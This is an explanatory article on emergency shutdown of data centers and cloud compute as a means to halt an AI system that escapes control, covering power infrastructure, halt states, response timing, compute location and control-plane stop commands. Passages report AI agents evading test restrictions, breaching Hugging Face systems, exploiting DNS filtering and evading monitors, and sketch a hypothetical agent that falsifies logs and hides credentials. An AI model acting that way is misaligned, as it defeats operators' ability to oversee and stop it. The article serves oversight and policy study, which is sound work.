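# Emergency Shutdown of Data Centers and Cloud Compute Fleets

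## What it means to halt a data center

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on data centers, as do companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose models run on thousands of specialized chips at once. An emergency shutdown deliberately halts some or all of a data center's equipment to prevent or limit harm. Operators have long prepared for shutdowns in fires, floods and electrical accidents. In 2026, shutdowns also came under debate as a way to stop an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

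Policy researchers call that situation loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), uses the definition from the research organization RAND, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The paper distinguishes loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure because in both of those cases there is an owner whom an authority can order to act.

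A recent case behind the debate occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) got around the restrictions on an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up an expert panel that will consider, among other things, a "kill switch" for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express (2026).

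### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines, commonly at 100,000 volts or more. A substation on or near the site lowers the voltage, and switchgear (banks of heavy breakers that connect, disconnect and protect circuits) divides the supply among the buildings. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The current next passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. If the grid supply fails, the UPS's batteries run the servers for some minutes while standby generators, usually diesel, start up and take over. From the UPS, distribution cabinets and overhead bars carry the power along the rows of racks, and power-supply units convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

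The effect of cutting power depends on where in this sequence the cut happens. If a utility disconnects the line outside the fence, the servers keep running on backup batteries and generators. If an operator opens a breaker between the UPS and the racks, those racks lose power immediately unless they have their own batteries, while the rest of the building keeps running. Some campuses also have on-site power plants and can run partly or wholly without the grid.

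Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Fans, chilled water and, in dense AI racks, liquid piped to plates on the chips carry that heat out of the building. If the cooling stops while the servers keep running, chips in a dense hall can reach their temperature limits within minutes. The chips slow down and then shut themselves off. Cooling failures therefore halt data centers by accident, but operators have good reason not to cause one on purpose, because the heat can damage equipment that would be unharmed if they cut the power at a breaker instead.

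### Owners, tenants and software

Who can halt the machines in a data center, and by what means, depends on who runs the site. A hyperscaler, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs very large data centers and rents out computing worldwide. In its own buildings it generally controls the power, the servers and the software, so it can halt machines through any of the three. In a colocation building, the owner supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants own and run the servers. The owner can cut power to a tenant's racks but usually cannot log in to the servers, while the tenant can end programs but does not control the generators. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that rents out mainly AI chips, often from colocation space. The AI developer, the chip owner and the building owner may then each control a different means of halting the same rack.

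AI developers use this hardware both for training, which produces a model, and for serving (also called inference), which runs the finished model for users. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it did. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

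Cloud software is divided into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane starts, stops, places and configures workloads, the programs that customers run. The data plane consists of the servers and network paths that run those programs and carry their traffic. The data plane can keep running when the control plane fails, which protects customers' services from faults in the management software. In an emergency this is a drawback, because an operator who loses the control plane loses the usual means of stopping workloads while they continue to run.

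### Five states of a halt

The word "halt" covers at least five states. From weakest to strongest, they are isolated, stopped, powered off, de-energized and held off.

An *isolated* server has no network traffic, but it still has power and still computes, so a training run with its data on local disks can continue until it finishes. Isolation does prevent an AI system from acting on the outside world through the internet, which may be the most urgent thing. Operators also have to cut the right connections, because an agent's own program and the model it calls may sit on different machines or in different buildings. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, since ending the agent's process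 may not be enough.

In the *stopped* state, the programs have ended but the servers are still on. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, comes close to this. Every research job sends an identifier with each request for model output. The engine running the model checks the identifier with Control Room and refuses the request if someone has marked the job as terminated. OpenAI puts the longest delay between instruction and halt at 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache that handles the volume of checks, and reports that the engines deny all requests if Control Room fails. Cloud systems usually do the opposite and keep work running when their management software goes down.

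Control Room falls slightly short of "stopped" in the strict sense because, as CIOL notes, a research job's own code may keep running after the model stops responding to it. Control Room covers only research; OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to the public. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and no independent test results support it.

The servers remain available for other work. On August 7, 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved the model into higher-security environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those figures imply that total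 use fell by only about 2 percent, so electricity use would have barely changed.

*Powered off* means that the servers themselves are off, though they may not stay off. A typical server keeps a small management controller running on standby power, and that controller can start the server again on command. Many servers also have a firmware setting that boots them whenever power returns, so a hall full of them can restart after a short power cut without anyone deciding to restart them.

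A *de-energized* building has no source supplying it with power. The everyday word *unplugged* is misleading because a data center can draw on more than one source. When a utility disconnects a site and the generators start, the site has lost the grid but is still fully energized. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly describes unplugging as cutting both the primary and the backup supply.

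A site is *held off* when it cannot restart without a human decision. In factory maintenance, for example, an electrician opens a breaker, puts a personal padlock on it and keeps the key until the work is done. A data center that has no power but is not held off may begin its normal startup sequence as soon as any power source returns.

### Where the time goes

The time it takes to halt a data center spans five stages: a person or system detects the problem, someone decides to act, the order is transmitted to whoever can carry it out, that party executes it, and someone verifies that it worked. Execution took the least time in the best-documented recent case, though public discussion tends to concentrate on it.

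In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room, which takes 35 seconds to execute a stop, would have shortened this episode only if a person or the monitor had sent it the instruction.

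OpenAI also expects its responders to pause the activity if they cannot determine conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. They therefore have to justify continuing, which is sensible when the evidence is unclear. The September run continued for five times the 30-minute limit after the alert.

Detection time may be harder to bound, because monitoring may miss an attack entirely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped notice in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this is weaker evidence than a blind test because it was claimed in hindsight about a known incident.

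Sending a stop order takes almost no time when the monitor and the stop system belong to the same company. Between companies, someone may first have to find the right telephone number. The method of verification depends on the state the order was meant to produce. For a de-energized site, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking the power draw, taking into account any known on-site generation, and perhaps using thermal imaging. For individual chips, it suggests cameras or physical inspection. None of these checks would show whether instructions sent before the shutdown are still taking effect elsewhere. Gulf News observes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment order it has already sent to a bank.

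### The unplugging argument

"Why wouldn't we just pull the plug?" is one of the most common responses to warnings about dangerous AI, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) observes. President Trump has given a version of it, quoted by Axios: people will "always have something to stop them." The reply has real force. AI models run on physical machines, the machines need electricity, and no amount of intelligence changes that. But a conclusion that people can always stop a dangerous system needs five premises:

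1. Someone can locate the hardware.
2. Someone can stop it quickly.
3. The work does not resume elsewhere.
4. The cost is low enough that someone will give the order.
5. Whoever can stop the hardware has the right to do so, and either is willing or will yield to compulsion in time.

The later sections test these premises against outages, fires, electrical codes, contracts and law.

It is not safe to assume that a rogue system can be located, halted quickly, or kept from resuming. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists watermarks and AI-text detection among the tools that might help trace such a system to its hardware, but says the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible." The time a halt takes depends on what is being halted, so 35 seconds to stop the model output of one registered job is a poor guide to the time needed to de-energize a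 campus. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a shutdown can harm outsiders when important non-AI computing shares the building. The company running the data center also loses revenue, which can make it less willing to shut down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on extinction risk from AI, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off what earns them money and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. A company that dismissed a weak warning might still respond differently to an attack in progress. Colgan and colleagues conclude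 that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. The section on government orders examines this conclusion.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses a similar "shutdown assumption" and raises against it the problems of distributed systems, human dependence and detection. Some critics go further and call kill switches impractical. The Indian Express attributes this view to "a majority of experts" but cites no survey, and some of the objections it collects are stronger than others. AI systems already run across many data centers, but the idea that swarms of agents might learn to dismantle a kill switch is conjecture about future systems. Even if the shutdown assumption fails, halting most of the sites may still slow an attack or give other defenses more time.

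### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options for halting a data center in six steps, with cutting the power last because they consider it the least precise and the most costly. They use "deployer" to mean the company that puts a developer's model to use.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI system conceals its activity, or no human is watching closely enough |
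| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
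| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties control the network paths, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computing outside US jurisdiction |

The sixth rung matters only when the others have failed. Colgan and colleagues see four ways for that to happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people cannot agree in time that control has been lost. These failures may not be independent, because a capable adversarial system could cause several at once by deceiving the people in charge or feeding them false logs. Multiplying four small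 probabilities together would therefore give false reassurance.

Colgan and colleagues use a deliberately modest hypothetical scenario. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation building. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates credentials under the firm's billing account and sends the firm falsified logs. The license gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Colgan and colleagues prefer this case to a civilizational emergency, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The evidence they cite for the scenario's early steps comes mostly from tests, in which agents have shown signs of evading monitoring and have acquired credentials their operators did not know about.

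The ladder's rungs do not correspond to the five states of a halt. Disconnecting the network, at the second or fifth rung, leaves the system isolated, and shutting down the model leaves it stopped. Disconnecting the site from the grid, at the top rung, may change nothing inside the building while the generators run. A cooperative data center operator on the fourth rung can do more than the utility on the sixth, because the operator also controls the backup power. The ladder also has no separate rung for keeping a site off once it is down.

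A single ladder of escalation doesn't account for how broadly each measure is applied. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up through networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners," the parties with the technical ability to carry out an order, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also has narrow and broad options with different side effects. An operator can block one address or sever many connections at the network level, and disconnect one chip or an entire data center at the infrastructure level. Cutting power to a few chips can therefore do less collateral damage than a wide network disconnection, although power is higher on the Brown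 ladder.

The right intervention depends on the incident. For a criminal who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking an address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for a combination of broader measures and more coordination. Anyone about to order an intervention would want to know where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Answering these questions takes time, mostly in the decide stage.

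### An invented example

We use one hypothetical case throughout. A developer serves a model from a 300-megawatt (MW) campus with its own gas plant, and from eleven leased sites of 15 MW each, which three companies run across five countries. The campus draws about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes. The leased sites add 165 MW, for a total of 465 MW.

Suppose that the developer's monitor detects the model doing something dangerous. If the utility disconnects the campus, the gas plant may keep it running. If the campus does go dark, 35 percent of the capacity remains, and since serving needs much less hardware than training, that may be ample for the model to continue. Stopping all of it takes action at twelve sites, and the slowest sets the time:

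$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + \max_i\,(t_{\text{transmit},i} + t_{\text{execute},i} + t_{\text{verify},i})$$

Here *i* runs over the twelve sites. The formula reflects a favorable case, in which one decision covers all of them. If each country or company has to decide for itself, the decision time also varies by site and moves inside the brackets. A complete halt also becomes less likely as the number of sites grows. If every site had an independent 95 percent chance of halting within an hour of the decision, the chance that all twelve would do so would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 percent.

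## Where frontier AI runs: a few large sites and many small ones

The unplugging argument assumes that someone can locate the hardware. This is easy for gigawatt campuses, which draw as much electricity as a city. But people who make the argument often confuse three kinds of concentration: capacity (a few sites hold most of the world's AI chips), ownership (a few companies own most of them), and workload (the model someone wants to stop runs at only a few sites). An emergency order depends on workload concentration, and a model can run at dozens of sites even if a handful of companies own nearly all the chips.

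### Capacity

The best public data on capacity come from *AI data centers*, an open database run by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, meaning power for computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch generally counts buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). Next are Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic (1,037 MW); Oracle's Abilene site, part of OpenAI's Stargate project (824 MW); Meta's Prometheus (676 MW); and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

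The ranking of the largest sites changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The five largest sites have 4.4 GW, or 28 percent of the power in the database. Epoch estimates that the database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. If power is a fair proxy for computing capacity, the five sites hold roughly 13 percent of the world total, or between 8 and 22 percent across that interval. That is a large share for five sites, but closing all of them would leave most of the world's AI chips running.

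Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find the sites. They start from news, company announcements and permits, then check satellite images for the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation that distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse. For example, when they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They estimate a site's power from its visible cooling units, or from its chips when they know the type and number. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's estimate is only 1.26 times Abilene's, so their ranking is uncertain.

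The method works worst on small sites. Epoch's threshold is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full buildout, with a lower one outside the United States. Epoch acknowledges that the smaller sites it misses could add up to significant computing power. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. In our hypothetical case, an analyst with satellite images would easily find the campus but probably miss most or all of the 15 MW leased sites.

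An older dataset has a similar gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to cover 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. It includes only systems with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leader was the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips to qualify. The researchers estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity even above that threshold. Within their sample, the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent. They consider the distribution broadly representative but warn that the country shares could change dramatically. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page, which hosts the dataset, now refers readers to the newer data center database.

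A site that looks negligible in a ranking can also be large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI data center in the world had about that much in the late summer of 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of past record holders.

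### Ownership

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Contacting these five companies could therefore help a great deal in an emergency shutdown, if they were willing to act.

Concentrated ownership helps less with finding the right building. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or roughly five million H100-equivalents. None of its sites is among the five largest by computing capacity in Epoch's database, and the fifth-largest has 769,000 H100-equivalents. Unless the database is missing a larger Google site, Google's chips must be spread across at least seven sites, and probably many more.

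The remaining 29 percent is harder to account for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to "Other" customers, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. A data center developer or outside investors may also own part of the hardware through a joint venture, so others besides the company whose name is on the building may have a say in switching it off.

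### Who runs the leading models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. The table summarizes the arrangements Epoch describes for five leading developers.

| Developer | Main sources of computing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; agreements with Google (2025) and Amazon (2026) |
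| Anthropic | Amazon and Google; CoreWeave since April 2026; all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own fleet, which it shares with cloud customers and other Google products |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's own fleet; rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | Its own Colossus sites, parts of which its parent company, SpaceX, rents to others |

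Anthropic is in a similar position to the developer in the hypothetical case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana at about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate for the total compute Anthropic used at that time is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. This one campus held around 40 percent of that total, and Anthropic has added other sites since.

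These totals leave out copies of the models that the developers do not run themselves. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon now does so through Bedrock. OpenAI shares in the revenue from Azure but has no operational control over the machines. Epoch estimates that counting Microsoft's share would raise OpenAI's total computing by around 25 percent, with 50 percent as an upper bound. Since OpenAI used only about half of its own computing in 2025 to serve models, the copies on Azure may have accounted for roughly a third of all the computing that served them. A shutdown order addressed to OpenAI alone could therefore leave many copies running, and OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft and Amazon to act as well.

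Resale adds more companies to the chain. Microsoft acquires some of its computing from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. If the neocloud leases space in a colocation building, a customer's job may involve Microsoft, the neocloud and the building's owner, and the customer may know only about Microsoft.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without going through its developer, so the developer has no customer list to search and no credentials to withdraw. The big clouds host these models alongside closed ones, and other companies run them on their own machines. The supply of hardware for such copies is also large. Epoch estimates that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems and much else.

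### What one copy needs

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, so memory sets the minimum hardware for one copy. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, so estimates have to start from open models. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model fits on a single server, with room for the text it is processing.

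The electricity needed is also modest. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first Colossus drew 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that rate, an eight-chip server accounts for 12 kW, about as much as ten American homes use. A model ten times as large would need around 80 chips and 120 kW.

Commercial services use far more hardware than this because they have to answer many people at once, quickly. OpenAI serves around a billion users. Developers also spread a single copy of a model over more chips than it needs to speed up its answers. But these are commercial requirements. A dangerous system might need only a few copies, and slow ones might be enough.

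In the hypothetical case, the campus accounts for 300 of the developer's 465 MW, or 65 percent. The table shows how many copies the remaining sites could run after successive shutdowns, if they devoted all their power to the model.

| Sites halted | Share of capacity halted | Possible copies at 12 kW each | Possible copies at 120 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38,750 | 3,875 |
| The campus | 65% | 13,750 | 1,375 |
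| The campus and ten leased sites | 97% | 1,250 | 125 |
| All twelve | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Any one of the eleven leased sites can keep the model running, and cloud software may automatically move the campus's work to these sites. Shutting down 97 percent of the capacity still leaves more than a hundred copies of even the larger model running.

Capacity affects how much harm a system can do in an hour. An agent that breaks into organizations by trying thousands of approaches in parallel would get much less done with 1,250 copies than with 38,750, and the organizations' defenders would gain time. Closing the campus first is therefore reasonable, although it would not stop the model.

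### Tracing a workload to a building

Suppose investigators know only the internet address an attack is coming from. They first ask the network provider which customer was using the address at the time. If the customer is a cloud company, it should be able to identify the account and virtual machine behind the traffic from its logs. If the model itself runs elsewhere, the investigators next need the credential the agent's program uses to call it. The company hosting the model can look up that credential in its request logs to find the servers that answered. An equipment inventory then links each server to a rack in a particular building.

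If a single hyperscaler runs everything, it has all of these records, and its engineers may be able to complete the search quickly. If the agent's program, the model and the building belong to different companies, investigators have to persuade or compel each in turn, and they may learn whom to ask next only from the previous company's answer.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for such a search. In the optimistic one, a rogue system has spread to a limited number of data centers, and responders easily find and shut them off. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The paper considers shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, if the system is confined to data centers, but finds it unclear whether shutdown is feasible at all if the system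 has spread widely beyond them.

The records can be misleading even when they exist. Know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to verify who rents their machines, help against a stranger using a false name but much less against a system that has taken over a legitimate account. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would pass every identity check because the cloud company has already verified the firm whose billing account the agent uses. Stolen credentials cause the same problem, and the account holder may not know what is running on the account.

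Governments could ask operators to keep a register of which model and project their chips are being used for, whether each job is training or serving, and how large it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a register at this level of detail fairly weak evidence, because an operator could probably falsify it and an adversary could split one workload to look like several. Those objections concern a state or company that wants to cheat on a treaty. An honest operator's register would still be valuable in an emergency, because nobody would have to reconstruct the same information from logs.

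Other proposals would track the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and follow it from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. It considers this feasible in the near term. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but it places chips that verify their own location among technologies that don't yet have working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could support location verification, though this is still some way from a system that works across millions of chips.

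A perfect chip registry would show responders which buildings held AI chips, but not which of them was running the dangerous model. Responders could shut down every building on the list, at enormous cost, or use the list to decide whose logs to search first. For the hypothetical developer's eleven leased sites, the list would be more useful than satellite images, because it would include a 15 MW hall full of AI chips even if the building looked ordinary.

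Most such registries would still not cover consumer hardware, though large models are hard to run on it at present. A high-end gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, so the 405-gigabyte model above would need at least thirteen cards, and it would run very slowly if it had to pass data among thirteen home computers over the internet. Smaller models fit on one card, and developers can compress large ones, which lose some quality as a result. If models with dangerous abilities become small enough to run on consumer hardware, investigators could have to search for individual computers in people's homes.

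### Training, and the model it leaves behind

The assumption that someone can locate the hardware is most reliable for training. A frontier training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together, and sites on that scale are hard to conceal. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity but about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Outsiders therefore seem to find the biggest training systems more easily than AI hardware in general, although companies also publicize them more. A developer that lost such a site could not replace it quickly, since even the fastest large projects take more than a few months to build.

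One reason to expect this advantage to shrink is that developers may divide a training run among several sites. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW by 2030 if trends continue, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power shortages to push companies toward training in several locations.

A given level of capability also needs a smaller share of the world's hardware as the total grows. According to Epoch AI, a developer with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If "dozens" means at least 24, each run would need no more than about 42,000 H100-equivalents. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, that is about 34 MW, well below the size at which Epoch normally begins tracking a site in the United States. Training at today's frontier still takes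 much more, so a halt at the largest sites would stop the most advanced training, but many other sites could still train models like those of a few years ago.

The more serious objection is that a finished model can run outside the site where it was trained. The 405 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit on an ordinary portable drive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* accordingly treats restrictions on training as less relevant once a dangerous system exists, and shifts attention to the hardware that runs it. The value of having training hardware concentrated in a few sites therefore depends on when someone notices the danger. If a monitor catches it during training, and no copy of the weights has left the site, halting one or a few large sites may be enough. If the danger appears after release, responders have to find every place that holds a copy,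 including sites that weren't used for training.

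## Stopping workloads through a cloud provider's own software

Once a company has found the machines running a dangerous system, its engineers can stop them without cutting the power by sending a command through the control plane, the software that routinely starts and stops programs. When this works, it is the fastest way to halt anything in a data center. There is good evidence about its speed because cloud companies have several times accidentally spread a harmful change through their own systems and then published a timeline.

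### How a stop command travels

The details differ between companies, but a stop command usually takes these steps:

1. An engineer signs in, and an identity service checks whether that person may stop this workload. For drastic commands, a company may also require a second person's approval.
2. The command changes a record in a configuration store, a database of what should be running. An entry that called for 500 copies of a model might now call for none.
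3. Controllers in each region read the record, compare it with what is actually running, and work out which machines have to change.
4. A small management program on each of those machines receives the instruction. It signals the workload to shut down cleanly and kills it if it is still running after a grace period. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing programs across many machines, the default grace period is 30 seconds.
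5. The management program reports that the workload has ended, and the controller updates its records.

The servers stay on throughout, so the result is the "stopped" state. If an engineer instead kills a program directly on its machine without changing its record in the configuration store, the controller will detect that a copy is missing and start another.

The fifth step can fail without anyone noticing. When a machine stops reporting to the controller, it may have stopped running, or it may have lost its network connection and still be running the workload. In an emergency, the operator would have to treat every machine that isn't reporting as still running until somebody checked it another way.

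Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Engineers generally give those systems their own sensors and valves, separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. But a stop command in a cloud relies on the same sign-in service, database, controllers and network as everything else.

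### Staged rollouts and the settings that bypass them

On February 28, 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed an established procedure to remove a few servers from part of its storage service, S3. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered part of the command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. A control plane that lets operators stop thousands of machines when necessary also makes it possible to stop them accidentally with a typing error.

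Cloud companies therefore introduce most changes in stages. A change goes first to a few test machines, then to a small share of one region, then to the rest of that region, and finally to other regions. Engineers wait at each stage to see whether errors rise. If a company with twelve regions waited an hour between regions, a change would take eleven hours to get from the first region to the last. That pace is acceptable for a software update but far too slow for an emergency stop.

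Some settings skip staged rollout because they have to be the same everywhere. When a company revokes a stolen password, for example, the password needs to stop working in every region right away. Usage limits, access rules and address records often spread quickly for similar reasons. An emergency stop for a whole fleet would need to use one of these fast paths.

Google's outage of June 12, 2025 illustrates both speeds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. On May 29, Google had added new code to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorized and within the customer's limits. Google released the code region by region without trouble, because no policy yet triggered the faulty part. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies such policies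 around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

Google's engineers were working on the failure within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The May code included a "red button," Google's term for a ready-made way to switch off that part of the system. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the incident, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. In some larger regions, the restarting programs then overloaded a database they shared, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

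The harmful policy spread in seconds, while the remedy took around 15 minutes to spread once engineers had it ready. A rehearsed emergency stop might spread in a time between those two. How soon engineers could start the rollout would depend on how much they had to diagnose first. In June 2025 they had to find a fault in their own code, whereas in an AI emergency they would have to identify which workload to stop.

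### An outage is not a halt

A change can spread worldwide in seconds without stopping the machines. Google's outage caused requests to its management systems to fail, but Google reported that existing streaming and infrastructure resources were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*. One customer, Converlens (2025), confirmed that its application servers and databases kept running and that its engineers could still reach them. A customer's command to stop a machine is a request to the management systems, so the outage may have made some machines harder to stop.

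The AWS outage of October 2025 is a clearer test. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives times for almost every stage. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, a software fault deleted the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Programs that tried to open a new connection to the database failed immediately. Many of those programs were AWS's own, including some that manage EC2, which rents out virtual machines.

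Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy for the entire outage, but attempts to start new ones failed or worked only intermittently through the night and morning. EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours and 2 minutes after the outage began. A dangerous AI system already running on EC2 would have lost the ability to expand in that region, but it could have kept running on the machines it had, unless it needed a service that had failed.

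The same fault may have made those machines harder to stop. The AWS system that manages physical servers holds a "lease" on each one and renews it every few minutes by checking the server's state. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually ran out. A server without a lease kept running its customers' machines, but it needed a new lease before those machines could change state again. AWS gives shutdown and reboot as examples of actions it tracks through the lease, but does not report how many stop commands failed.

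Engineers repaired the database's address record at 2:25 a.m., but so many servers needed a new lease at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers reduced the incoming work, restarted parts of the manager and restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m. Some servers could therefore have been without a lease for up to five hours and 40 minutes.

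A customer trying to stop a machine that night might have been blocked at sign-in, before the lease mattered. Until 1:25 a.m., many customers got errors when they tried to sign in to the AWS console, and they could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

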